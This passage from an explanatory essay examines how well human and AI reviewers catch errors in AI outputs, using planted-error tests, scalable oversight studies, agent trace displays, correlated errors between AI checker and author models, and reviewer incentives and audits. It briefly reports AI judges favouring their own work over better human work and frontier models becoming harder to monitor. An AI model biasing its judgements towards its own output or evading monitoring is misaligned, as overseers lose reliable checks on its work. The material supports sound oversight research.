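| Gain after the cost of checking | 11 minutes | 0.2 minutes | −0.25 minutes |
| Escaped errors per 1,000 outputs | 20 | 2 | 5 |

The error rate falls tenfold, but the harm that a check prevents falls 16-fold, from 12 minutes to 0.75, because reviewers also catch a smaller share of the errors. An office that used the new error rate with the old catch rate would keep checking, at a small loss. It would also expect escaped errors to fall to a tenth of their previous number, when they would fall only to a quarter.

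If the office stopped checking, ten errors per 1,000 outputs would escape, twice as many as with the tired reviewer but half as many as before the upgrade. Alternatively, it could try to restore the catch rate to 80%, which would be worthwhile only if the remedy took no more than 0.45 minutes per output.

### Measuring the catch rate with planted errors

Auditing approved outputs can reveal errors the reviewer missed, but it is slow when errors are rare. If the refund reviewer catches 60% of errors, about 1.6% of the decisions that pass review are wrong, so finding 20 missed errors would take around 1,200 audits. Planting errors is quicker. The office mixes outputs it knows are wrong with the real ones and counts how many the reviewer catches.

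Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), in *EduPanel*, tested whether 12 experts would catch errors planted in an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. The system rated 12 videos from one to five on ten aspects, and the researchers secretly changed some of the ratings by at least two points. The experts had already rated the videos themselves, and their instructions warned them that the AI could be wrong. They caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the AI's sound ratings.

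The reviewers noticed larger errors more often, catching 29% of two-point errors, 41% of three-point errors and 55% of four-point errors. They also caught more of the ratings that were too generous (51%) than too harsh (40%). A single figure for *d* therefore depends on which errors the office plants. If it plants only absurd ones, it will overestimate how many errors its reviewers catch.

Errors planted to test reviewers need checking too. Dong and colleagues changed 34 ratings but excluded eight from the results, either because the experts disagreed too much or because nobody could have confirmed the error from the video alone. An office that skipped this check would blame its reviewers for missing changes that weren't really errors or that they couldn't have found.

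A small test gives only a rough estimate. If the refund reviewer catches 12 of 20 planted errors, the best estimate of *d* is 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. Checking refunds pays for itself when *d* is above 37.5%, which is just inside that range, so the check may still cost more than it saves. If the reviewer catches 24 of 40, the range narrows to about 43% to 75%, which is enough to justify the check. Reviewing 40 refunds with planted errors takes two hours.

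Planting errors also makes errors more common, which may raise the catch rate. The 300 weekly refunds contain about 12 real errors, so adding 12 planted ones doubles the number the reviewer could find. Spreading the test over several months reduces this distortion. The office must also make sure no planted error reaches a customer, for example by giving each one a claim number that the payment system rejects.

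A test with many errors is still useful for comparing reviewers. In Peltier and Becker's experiment, the students who did best when half the screens contained the target, a T, also tended to do best when only a tenth did, with a correlation of 0.67. The more accurate students also took longer to decide that a screen had no T. Accuracy can vary widely between people. In an earlier study that Peltier and Becker cite, three of 40 participants found none of the rare targets and eight found all of them. An office with several reviewers should therefore not assume that one reviewer's results apply to the rest.

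### Do planted errors make reviewers better?

Airports in many countries already plant fake threats, mainly to train and monitor screeners. Their X-ray machines occasionally add an image of a gun or a bomb to the scan of a real bag, and notify the screener afterwards that the threat was fictitious. Becker and colleagues wanted to know whether planted targets also help people find real ones.

Students searched for rare target letters, and some sessions included extra screens that always had a target planted in them. After each extra screen, the computer showed where the letter was. Students found more of the real targets in these sessions than in ordinary ones, and false alarms stayed rare. In a version that tracked eye movements, they found 75.6% of the real targets when the extra screens were included and 68.0% when they weren't.

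The benefit didn't extend to targets that the researchers never planted. When students had to look for both a T and an O but every planted target was a T, they became better at finding Ts and no better at finding Os. This may be because they looked first at shapes that resembled the letter they had seen most often, while eye tracking showed that they didn't examine more of the screen. An office that plants only wrong dates may train its reviewers to find wrong dates without helping them notice missing clauses.

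Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, found less benefit from planted targets. In the screening programme they studied, two radiologists read each image and a third settled disagreements. They tested whether one reader could replace the first two if the time saved went into reading extra images with planted targets. Laboratory volunteers looked for faint letters or for blurred spots that imitated tumours. The planted images raised the share of images containing a target from 4% to 44%.

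The volunteers found more targets under the new system but also raised more false alarms, and the experiments provided no convincing evidence that they had become better at telling targets from non-targets. In the first experiment, they also took longer to declare an image clear, 22.8 seconds instead of 13.5, so counting images understates the time the new system needed. Chen and Howe concluded that they couldn't recommend a clinical trial. With only seven pairs of initial readers each, the experiments could have missed a modest improvement.

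The two sets of results may differ because the targets differ. People who search more effectively find more Ts without raising more false alarms, because a black T on a white screen is unmistakable once someone looks at it. A faint blur remains doubtful however long someone looks, so people who expect more tumours report more of them, both real and false. In office work, a wrong date is like the T, and a summary that may overstate an agreement is like the blur.

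Planting errors continuously also takes a lot of review time. The eye-tracking experiment used one planted screen for every three real ones. At that rate, the office would add 100 fake refunds a week, which would take five hours to review. If the catch rate rose by the same 7.6 percentage points, the extra catches would prevent about three hours of harm. The office would do better to plant errors occasionally, as a test.

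### Changing what reviewers hear and what they answer

Many other remedies for the low-prevalence effect have failed. Becker and colleagues list several, including making people wait before they answer, showing them half the image at a time and pointing out the areas they haven't looked at yet. In one experiment, the effect vanished when people had to pick the item that looked most like a target, but returned when they had to say whether that item was one.

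Changing the feedback people get can help them miss fewer targets. Epping and colleagues ran a field experiment with 290 users of DiagnosUs, an app on which people compete for small prizes by labelling medical images. A third of the images had known answers, and users learned after each of these whether they were right. Of the images without feedback, 20% showed cancerous cells. When 20% of the images with feedback also showed cancerous cells, individual users missed 35% to 40% of the cancerous cells in the images without feedback. When half of the images with feedback showed cancerous cells, users missed fewer but raised more false alarms.

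Asking for a probability instead of a yes or no worked even better, provided that the researchers averaged several people's answers and then corrected the average. The uncorrected averages were consistently too low. Among images with an average of roughly 30% to 40%, about three-quarters showed cancerous cells. After the researchers used the known images to correct for this, groups of nine missed about 9% of the cancerous cells and raised false alarms on about 3% of the healthy ones. Groups of nine who voted yes or no missed 28% of the cancerous cells. The miss rate stayed high when the researchers corrected each person's answers but not the group's average.

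Using nine reviewers is practical when each one only glances at a picture. In the imaginary office, nine people would spend a total of 270 minutes reading one contract clause, whose expected harm is only 120 minutes. The office could still use part of this method by asking its one reviewer how likely each clause is to be wrong and comparing the answers with the results of planted errors and audits. If a third of the clauses that the reviewer rates at 10% turn out to be wrong, clauses with that rating are worth checking again.

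### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Reviewers can guard against over-reliance by reaching their own answer first. Someone who has already decided that a refund is due has a reason to stop and think when the AI refuses it. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that used measures of this kind, such as making people wait for the AI's explanation. People accepted less of the AI's wrong advice, but also less of its right advice.

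The evidence from experts is mixed. Dong and colleagues' experts gave their own ratings before seeing the AI's, and the planted errors seldom misled them. When the AI's rating was a planted error, they changed 21% of their ratings, and only 17% of those changes moved towards the AI's rating. The physicians also answered first, but they changed 17 of the 48 correct answers that the AI contradicted. Neither study had a comparison group that saw the AI's answer straight away, so their results don't show how much answering first helped.

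A reviewer who decides before seeing the AI's answer has to do the task themselves. For a yes-or-no question, such as whether to pay a refund, this might add only a minute or two to the check. For a long report, the reviewer would have to write a draft before reading the AI's, and the office would save nothing by using AI. The reviewer could instead list beforehand the three or four points the report must get right, although none of these experiments tested that.

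### False assurance

If reviewers often miss errors, a rule that requires human review may do harm by making people feel safer than they are. Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, made this argument in 2022 after examining 41 policies that call for human oversight. He concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them, so the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable and let agencies and suppliers blame the person who was supposed to catch the error. Laws that require human oversight, such as the EU's AI Act, are open to the same objection.

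Suppose an agency can choose between an AI system that is wrong 2% of the time and a cheaper one that is wrong 10% of the time. It buys the cheaper one because a person will review every decision. If the agency assumes that reviewers catch 90% of errors, it expects 1% of final decisions to be wrong. If reviewers actually catch 60%, then 4% will be wrong, twice the error rate of the more accurate system with no reviewer.

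One reply is that a reviewer who misses many errors can still be worth having. Checking the office's contract clauses saves 70 hours a week even though 40% of the errors get through, and the physicians made almost five times as many good changes as bad ones. Green's argument is strongest against using review as proof that a system is safe, and weaker when review is one imperfect safeguard among others and agencies don't buy worse systems because of it. A survey of policies can't show how often agencies buy worse systems for that reason.

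Defenders of oversight can also argue that catch rates depend on how the work is set up. In the maze task, people accepted no wrong routes when the display made the errors obvious. Green could reply that a rule requiring only a human reviewer does not ensure such a display. He proposes that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using it, produce evidence that the planned oversight works, and obtain public approval.

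Under that proposal, a government could drop the requirement for a reviewer and never introduce the stricter scrutiny, leaving the same algorithms running with nobody checking them. People who want a human decision-maker for accountability or contestability would object even if the reviewer caught few errors. A government could prevent that lapse in checking by keeping the requirement and adding a duty to measure and publish the catch rate. In the example, the agency would then have to admit that 4% of the decisions it issued were wrong, which would make the cheaper system much harder to justify.

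## Using AI to help people check

A reviewer who catches 60% of errors might catch more, or finish sooner, with help from another AI system. Scalable oversight refers to methods, often using AI, that let people judge work they couldn't judge well or fast enough alone. Much of the research is about future AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes the aim as enabling a weaker system to reliably supervise a stronger one. An office can also use the same methods for ordinary work, to raise the catch rate, *d*, or lower the cost of checking, *k*.

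To help check a refund decision, for example, an AI system could gather evidence, such as the delivery record and the relevant part of the refund policy, and leave the verdict to the reviewer. It could act as a critic and list possible mistakes in the decision. It could also judge the decision in the reviewer's place, so that no person sees the case. In a debate, two AI systems argue for and against the refund, and the reviewer decides which is right.

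Evidence and criticism help a reviewer find an error faster, but the reviewer still has to confirm it. An AI judge cuts *k* to almost nothing, and *d* then depends entirely on the AI. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) explains that in a debate, the person assesses the arguments instead of doing the underlying task. It also describes recursive reward modelling, which trains AI evaluators to supervise other AI evaluators, with human judgement at the top of the chain. According to the paper, the evidence for debate is mainly theoretical, and it is too early to rank these methods for AI agents that do open-ended work.

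### Google DeepMind's fact-checking experiment

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, has the most detailed comparison of these kinds of help. It used 1,918 sentences from answers that the chatbot Gemini gave real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers had labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the majority label counted as the right answer.

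The AI checker was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro. It split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, explained what they showed and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and took the most common verdict. Its confidence was the share of usable runs that gave that verdict.

The AI checker was right on 87.7% of the sentences. The 475 people who checked them without AI help, recruited online and not selected for fact-checking skill, were right 75.1% of the time on average. A majority vote of the five or six people who saw each sentence was right 80.6% of the time. (The paper's appendix gives 84.7% for the majority vote, which is still below the AI.)

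Jain and colleagues then sent people only the 280 sentences on which the AI's confidence was 62% or less. The AI was right on 60.5% of these, and the people's majority vote was right on 71.3%. Using the majority vote for the 280 and the AI's verdict for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. When people also saw the AI's search results and selected quotations, their majority vote was right on 84.5% of the 280, and overall accuracy reached 91.3%. They chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they tested it on, so the gain might be smaller on new sentences.

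The AI was confident about 1,638 sentences, which nobody reviewed, and it was wrong on about 125 of them. These made up three-quarters of all the errors left at the end. Even if reviewers had made no mistakes on the other 280 sentences, overall accuracy would have risen only to 93.5%.

The extra accuracy took roughly 100 hours of work, because people reviewed each of the 280 sentences five or six times and completed about 15 reviews an hour. The reviews produced about 67 more right answers than the AI's own verdicts, or one for every hour and a half of reviewing. An office would want this only for errors that each waste more than an hour and a half. Every form of AI help that Jain and colleagues tried increased the time people spent on each sentence, so the quotations raised *k* as well as *d*.

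### Evidence or a verdict?

The researchers gave different groups different parts of the AI's output to find out which parts were useful. The table shows how often individual reviewers were right on the 280 sentences. The 45% is calculated from the other two figures in its row.

| What reviewers saw | All 280 sentences | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
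| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

Seeing the AI's reasoning and verdict helped people most when the AI was right and harmed them most when it was wrong. The two effects nearly cancelled out, and the overall gain over no help wasn't statistically significant. Search results and quotations were the only form of help that improved accuracy when the AI was right without reducing it when the AI was wrong. The pages the AI found may have contained the right answer even when its conclusion was wrong.

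Whether to show the AI's verdict depends on how often the AI is right on the cases that reach the reviewer. If people's accuracy in each column stayed the same, showing the verdict would produce more accurate decisions than showing only the evidence if the AI were right more than about 74% of the time. But at about 76%, the AI would be as accurate without a reviewer. An office that sends only doubtful cases to a person should therefore usually hide the verdict.

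The debate group saw two full sets of reasoning, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it wasn't. Individuals in this group were right 64.9% of the time, slightly less often than with no help, though the difference could be due to chance. The arguments neither misled people when the AI's main verdict was wrong nor helped them when it was right. People may have ignored the arguments because there was twice as much text as in any other version. The AI also hadn't been trained to argue both sides. In this study everyone could search the web, whereas earlier studies, according to Jain and colleagues, found that debate helps when the debaters know something the judge doesn't, for example because only they can read the source.

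The researchers offered some people an extra hour's pay for getting at least 80% of their answers right, but those who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict still followed its errors. This bonus was much more generous than the one in the emissions experiment, so small rewards can't fully explain over-reliance.

### What happened when reviewers had practised

The benefit of the AI's help disappeared in a later round with the same pool of people, many of whom now had practice. Without help, individuals were right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1% in the first round. On the 280 doubtful sentences, their unaided accuracy was 74.1%. Search results and quotations no longer made a significant difference. Showing everything, including the AI's verdict and confidence, lowered accuracy on those sentences to 70.0%.

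Practice may also explain part of the earlier improvement from 89.3% to 91.3%. The people who produced the first figure were new to the task, but the experiment that produced the second allowed previous participants. In the later round, majority votes on the doubtful sentences gave an overall accuracy of 90.3% without help and 90.5% with quotations. This comparison is the most relevant to an office with permanent reviewers, and it suggests that the AI's evidence improves accuracy very little once people know the task.

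Newer AI systems may find better evidence than one built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, and may also be right more often on the sentences people found hard. The experiment can't show which change matters more. An office that adopts an AI assistant should compare assisted and unassisted reviewers again after a few months, because a test on the first day may overstate the benefit.

### A wider range of tasks

A follow-up led by Rishub Jain, who also worked on the first experiment, found less benefit. For *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions. The questions came from eight datasets and covered factual puzzles, signs of deception by an AI model, and potentially unsafe plans by AI agents. The researchers chose tasks on which both people and AI make many mistakes.

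The majority answer from three people was right on 62.5% of the questions, and Anthropic's Sonnet model was right on 65.3%. People were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7%, so someone who always knew which answer to trust would have been right on 78%. The practical methods achieved almost none of this gain. The researchers tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and type of help. Even with the best routing rule for each combination, the average result was 0.3 percentage points worse than using whichever of the two sources was more accurate.

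Help from AI also made people less likely to correct its mistakes. In one version, people saw up to three possible answers from Sonnet in random order, each with a short justification. Their overall accuracy hardly changed, at 61.7%, but on the questions Sonnet got wrong on its own, their accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. When Sonnet's top answer was wrong and another answer on the list was right, people seldom chose the right one, doing so only 11% of the time on the deception questions.

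In the other version, Google's Gemini split each question into parts, filled in the answers it was confident about, and left the rest to the person. On one dataset it filled in 96% of the parts, so people mostly approved its work. Overall accuracy rose to 64.5%, but accuracy on the questions Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%.

Shi and colleagues warn that these comparisons between groups don't prove that the help caused the drop. The assistants also had no web search, which put them at a disadvantage on the factual questions. They could offer answers and explanations but not quotations from real web pages, so the results don't contradict the earlier finding that such quotations can help.

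An office that measured only how often its final decisions were right could easily miss this damage, because the first version would look almost harmless and the second would look like an improvement. It has to measure the catch rate separately, on outputs it knows are wrong.

### Reviewing what an agent did

Checking an AI agent's work is harder than checking a sentence, because the error may come from something the agent did twenty steps earlier. Agents usually keep a record of their steps for people to review. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar et al., 2026) reports three studies of how well people use such records, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. The agent in the studies, Magentic-UI, operates a web browser and records its plan, each action and a series of screenshots.

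In the first study, participants gave the agent three tasks at once and supervised it. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 finished attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the children's price and estimated it. Three people noticed, but none of them found the right answer. Participants complained that the record was long and repetitive, and many looked mainly at the final result.

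The second study tried three ways to summarise the record. People identified 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a list of the requirements for a right answer and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between summaries, so some of the gap may be due to errors that were easier to spot. Still, people who approved a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process seemed reasonable, and a flowchart shows a reasonable plan clearly but doesn't show mistakes in carrying it out.

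For the third study, the researchers built a new display around the list of requirements and assumptions. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, along with links to the relevant step and screenshot. Each participant judged four finished tasks with the old display and four with the new one, and half the tasks in each set had wrong answers.

| | Old display | New display |
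|---|---|---|
| Judgements that were right | 73% | 77% |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when approving a wrong answer (out of 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The three rows of counts and times are more useful to an office than the overall accuracy. The counts are derived from the study's published averages. The catch rate was 54% with both displays, and the small rise in accuracy came entirely from fewer false alarms. For the errors that people caught, *k* was lower with the new display, but with so few participants that difference could be due to chance. The participants' greater confidence in wrong answers is a concern, because a reviewer who feels sure is less likely to ask a colleague.

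The green ticks may have contributed to this confidence. The researchers wrote the annotations by hand, based on the agent's own record, so the display showed the agent's verdicts as well as the evidence. A requirement got a tick even if the agent had wrongly recorded it as met. In the maze experiments, by contrast, people could see that a suggestion was wrong because the highlighted route went through a wall.

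Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues let participants use the web freely, and many did the task themselves. That may have hidden some of the new display's benefit. It also suggests that participants caught a larger share of errors than they would in a busy office, where several said they wouldn't take so much trouble.

### AI reviewers and planted errors

An AI critic or judge has to find the errors itself, and researchers can measure its catch rate as they would a person's, by planting errors. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to eleven AI systems, including general models and two commercial reviewing tools. The first set of errors was too easy, and the models found nearly all of them, so Litvak made the test harder by deleting information as well as inserting mistakes.

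The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 errors, and the worst caught 30. All the systems together caught 93. Running the same model three times found no additional errors, so the improvement came from using different systems. The seven errors that none of them caught were all omissions. For example, Litvak had removed one paper's statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions. No system flagged the omission, which can hide selective reporting. A list of what a paper should include might help, but Litvak didn't test this.

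The low price of an AI review can be misleading because it excludes the time a person spends assessing the comments. GPT-5.5 cost about 30 cents per paper and caught 71 of the 100 planted errors, but it produced 512 comments on the ten papers. Some of the other comments probably identified real faults in the original papers, but nobody checked how many. If a person took two minutes to assess each comment, that would add about an hour and three-quarters per paper to *k*.

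Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, measured false alarms. They planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers on astrophysics and machine learning, and tested twelve AI reviewers on those papers and on clean copies. Most reviewers had false-positive rates below 10%. The best overall catch rates were 71% in astrophysics and 81% in machine learning. AI systems also scored the results, and the researchers compared that scoring with a human's judgement on only one paper.

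The catch rate depended heavily on the kind of error and the tools the reviewer had. In astrophysics, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, caught 91% of the numerical errors when it had detailed instructions and could run calculations, but only 27% of the errors about what other papers had found. Skepthical, a system the researchers built, has to retrieve and read the cited papers, and it caught 47% of the errors about other papers' findings. In machine learning, retrieval gave no advantage, probably because the models' training had already covered the literature.

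A single figure such as 71% is therefore a poor guide to how an AI reviewer would do on an office's work. An office whose errors are mostly wrong totals could expect much better results than one whose errors are mostly misread sources. Litvak adds that nobody knows how closely planted errors resemble those that occur naturally in papers.

### When can AI replace the human check?

The AI checker's catch rate of 71% is higher than the 60% for the imaginary office's reviewers, and the AI costs cents. These figures support replacing the reviewers with AI only if the checker's errors are independent of the author's and someone has measured the checker's catch rate on the work in question.

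To see why independence matters, suppose that the author and the checker are both AI systems with error rate *p*. The checker does the task itself and raises an alarm if its answer differs from the author's. It misses an error when both are wrong. Let *φ* (the Greek letter phi) be the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the two systems are always wrong together. The probability that both are wrong is

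*p*² + *φ* × *p* × (1 − *p*)

Dividing by *p* gives the share of the author's errors that the checker misses, and subtracting that share from one gives the catch rate:

*d* = (1 − *p*) × (1 − *φ*)

If both systems are wrong on 2% of contract clauses and their errors are independent, the checker catches 98% of the author's errors. Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.60 between the errors of Sonnet and Gemini, two models from different companies. At that correlation, the checker would catch only 39%. The correlation between a person's errors and a model's was 0.41, at which the checker would catch 58%. These correlations come from hard questions and could differ for contract clauses. These estimates also count two different wrong answers as a miss, although the disagreement would reveal the error.

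Litvak's results show the same problem. If the eleven systems had missed errors independently, the chance of all of them missing a given error would have been about one in 6,500. In fact, seven out of 100 errors were missed by all eleven.

The next table applies the two catch rates to the office's 100 weekly clauses and shows the staff hours gained per week. It assumes that the reviewer recognises 90% of the real errors the checker flags and 60% of those it doesn't, because confirming a flaw is easier than finding one. It ignores the cost of running the checker.

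| | Independent errors (checker catches 98%) | Correlation of 0.60 (checker catches 39%) |
|---|---|---|
| Person reads every clause, no AI checker | 70 | 70 |
| Person reads only flagged clauses | 174 | 70 |
| Person reads every clause, with the flags | 129 | 94 |

The office should stop reading unflagged clauses if errors are independent. If errors are correlated, it should keep reading everything, because skipping the unflagged clauses would leave it no better off than before it had the checker. An office that wrongly assumed independence would expect to gain 174 hours a week but would gain only 70.

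The last row assumes that people catch 60% of the errors the checker missed. If those errors are also hard for people, the figure will be lower. At 30%, reading every clause would gain only 57 hours, and the office should read only the flagged clauses. The choice therefore depends on how well people catch the errors that remain after the AI check, which an overall comparison between people and AI doesn't measure.

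An AI judge may also be biased towards AI work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports on six recent models that the research group Epoch AI tested on its own staff's work. The tasks included graphic design and planning research projects (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). None of the models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, yet they preferred their own output to better human work. A model with this preference would be a poor judge of whether its own draft needs a human reader.

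More capable models may not solve this. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which greater capability didn't reduce the models' preference for their own work and sometimes increased it. Using another company's model as the checker should help with this preference, but the correlation of 0.60 shows the two models may still make many of the same mistakes.

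Giving the checker something the author didn't have is a more promising way to make its errors independent of the author's. Skepthical read the cited papers, and Claude Code ran the calculations. For refunds, the checker could look up the delivery record instead of rereading the author's explanation. It would then catch an error caused by a misleading customer letter, even if the author and the checker were copies of the same model.

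The second premise requires a measured catch rate, which costs less to obtain for an AI checker than for a person because the checker can review thousands of test cases cheaply. The office can start with real errors that its reviewers and audits have found, and count how many the checker flags. But this collection leaves out errors that people missed, so it may overstate the checker's catch rate on the cases where the office would rely on it most. The office can fill some of the gaps by planting errors, particularly omissions. It also needs to audit a random sample of the outputs the checker passed, as it does with those its reviewers approve.

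The office has to repeat these tests whenever either model changes, since the new pair may have different errors in common. The problem may grow, because frontier models are becoming harder to oversee, according to the UK AI Security Institute's pre-release tests, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The office can tolerate a poorly measured checker for summaries of routine meetings, which would otherwise go out unchecked. But it should measure the checker's catch rate before using it on contract clauses, where it would replace a human check that saves 70 hours a week.

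## Who bears the cost of checking and of errors

So far, the imaginary office has both done the checking and suffered the harm from errors. In practice, the reviewer spends the time, while the employer, a client or the public suffers most of the harm. A check can therefore be worthwhile overall but not for the reviewer.

Suppose the refund reviewer earns a fixed amount per decision, so a three-minute check costs her three minutes' pay. At an error rate of 4% and a catch rate of 60%, she gains from checking only if a missed error costs her more than 125 minutes' pay. The office loses 200 minutes to an average error, but she may face only an awkward conversation. If she approves everything without reading it, she saves 15 hours a week, and her approvals look the same as before.

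The mismatch can also lead to too much checking. A compliance manager who is blamed for errors but doesn't pay for reviewers' time may demand a check of every meeting summary, even though the office loses 34 hours a week as a result.

### A worker who decides how hard to check

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task by hand or delegate it to an AI system. If she delegates, she chooses a checking effort from 0 to 1 and redoes the task if she finds an error. Workers differ in execution efficiency, which determines how much effort the task takes by hand, and in checking skill, which determines how many errors they find for a given effort. Each worker chooses what is best for herself.

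In the paper's default example, a worker gets 75% of tasks right by hand and the AI system gets 65% right at no cost. The table shows the stakes, in arbitrary units, for a worker with an execution efficiency of 0.5. The employer bears 30% of the cost of the worker's effort, for instance through higher pay.

| | Worker | Employer |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from a right result | 8 | 14 |
| Loss from a wrong result | 6 | 12 |
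| Cost of doing the task by hand | 2.5 | 0.75 |
| Cost of checking at full effort | 1 | 0.3 |

The next table follows from the paper's formulas.

| | What the worker does | Worker's payoff | Employer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | Does the task by hand | 2.0 | 6.75 |
| AI, checking skill 0.15 | Delegates and checks nothing | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| AI, checking skill 1 | Delegates and catches 58% of errors | 4.0 | about 8.5 |

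The worker with a skill of 0.15 has good reason not to check the AI system's output. The system is wrong 35% of the time, and catching an error is worth 8 units to her after subtracting the effort of redoing the task. At her skill, checking catches errors at a rate of at most 30% per unit of effort. Checking therefore returns at most 0.35 × 0.30 × 8 = 0.84 units per unit of effort, which is less than she puts in. The employer would like her to check, because a caught error is worth 18.75 units to it and it bears less than a third of the effort. But even if she checked as hard as she could, the employer's payoff would be only 6.1, less than if she did the task by hand.

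### Why small differences can have large effects

At this efficiency, workers start checking when their skill exceeds about 0.18, and the amount they check then rises steeply but smoothly. AI raises the employer's payoff only if the worker's skill is above about 0.37.

The change is abrupt when a worker has to prepare before she can spot any errors. Huang and colleagues try a version of the model in which the first bit of effort finds very little. With the other figures unchanged, a worker with a skill of 0.44 checks nothing, while one with a skill of 0.45 checks at full effort, and the employer's payoff jumps from 4.9 to 7.0.

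Workers can also switch abruptly between working by hand and delegating. In the main version of the model, a worker's payoff is linear in the share of the task she delegates, so she delegates all of it or none, just as Deming's factory inspects all its parts or none. For workers with little checking skill, the switch happens at an efficiency of about 0.72. At a checking skill of 0.15, a worker with an efficiency of 0.73 does the task by hand, and the employer's payoff is 7.1. A worker with the same skill but an efficiency of 0.71 delegates the task and checks nothing, and the employer's payoff is 4.9.

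A better AI system can leave the employer worse off. For example, a worker with a skill of 0.15 and an efficiency of 0.8 works by hand when the AI system is 65% accurate, and the employer's payoff is 7.2. If the system's accuracy rises to 70%, she delegates to it without checking, and the employer's payoff falls to 6.2.

These results come from a model, not from observations of workers. To show how real data could supply the model's parameters, Huang and colleagues use records of 33 clinicians reading chest X-rays with and without AI, and work through one clinician's results. Of 38 cases, the clinician got 17 right working alone and 15 right with the AI system's output, while the AI system got 14 right. Huang and colleagues infer that the clinician caught about 9% of the AI system's errors, but this estimate depends on a difference of one case. They also leave out cases in which a clinician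 overrode a correct AI answer. They present the exercise as an illustration, not a test of the model.

### Paying reviewers for accuracy

An employer might try to solve the problem by paying for right answers, but this gets more expensive as the AI system improves. Suppose the refund office pays a bonus for every right decision. A check raises the chance of a right decision by *p* × *d*, or 2.4 percentage points, so a three-minute check is worth the reviewer's time only if the bonus exceeds 125 minutes' pay. But she would earn the bonus on almost every decision, including all those the AI system got right without her, so the office would pay more than 600 hours' wages a week for 15 hours of checking.

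Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that this problem is general. If the bonus is proportional to the number of right answers, the payment needed to sustain a given level of effort grows at least in proportion to 1/*p*. More elaborate payment rules have the same problem if they depend only on whether the final answers are right, even when the employer checks only a random sample of those answers. The proof assumes that a reviewer's pay can't be negative.

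Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon had already described a version of this problem, which they call the human–AI contracting paradox. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, they conclude that a firm may rationally delay adopting a better AI system, forgo human review, or prefer a less reliable system that keeps people alert.

Yin and colleagues propose paying reviewers for catching planted errors instead. If the refund office plants errors in 5% of decisions, a bonus of 100 minutes' pay for each one caught is just enough to make checking worthwhile. The reviewer catches nine of the 15 planted errors a week and earns 15 hours' pay for the 15 hours her checks take. The bonuses cost the same however rarely the AI system errs, provided that reviewers can't recognise planted errors without doing the check.

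Rewards for effort can also go wrong. *When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2026) starts from the rule that a person accepts the AI system's answer unless their own is more likely to be right by enough to justify the effort. If avoiding the effort is worth a tenth of what is at stake, someone who would be right 85% of the time accepts the answer of an AI system that is right 76% of the time.

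In one experiment, 180 people classified distorted photographs with an AI system's answers available to them. One group earned a bonus for every picture they classified correctly without accepting the AI system's answer, and some of them sacrificed accuracy to pursue it. Another group could earn a larger bonus, but only on pictures where the AI system had low confidence. This targeted bonus reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy compared with a group that earned only a fixed reward for right answers. But it gives people no extra reason to look for errors the AI system makes confidently.

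Training may help a reviewer with little skill more than a bonus would. In the example from Huang and colleagues, if the employer gives up one unit of its own gain to raise the worker's reward for a correct result from 8 to 9, the worker with a skill of 0.15 still checks nothing, and the employer's payoff falls from 4.9 to 4.25.

### Random audits of reviewers

Economists call a related problem costly verification. *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) describes people who each know their own resources, which others can learn only by paying for an inspection. A contract between them has to make honest reporting worthwhile without an inspection every time. A reviewer's approval is a similar report, because it implies she made a check her employer didn't see.

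Let *v* be the probability that the employer audits a decision, and *F* the penalty if the audit shows that the reviewer skipped the check. Skipping saves her *k* but costs her *v* × *F* on average. If she has nothing else at stake, she will check when

*v* × *F* > *k*

If the refund office audits 5% of decisions, the penalty for skipping a check has to exceed 60 minutes' pay. The office could impose it by withholding part of a bonus. The 15 weekly audits take 45 minutes, at three minutes each, and help ensure that staff do the checks, which prevent 24 hours of harm. With a larger penalty, the office could audit fewer decisions.

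This calculation assumes that an audit can show whether the check took place. A log might show that the reviewer never opened the delivery record, but it can't show whether she read it. If the auditor can only redo the decision, a skipped check comes to light only when the decision contains an error that the check would have caught. The condition then becomes

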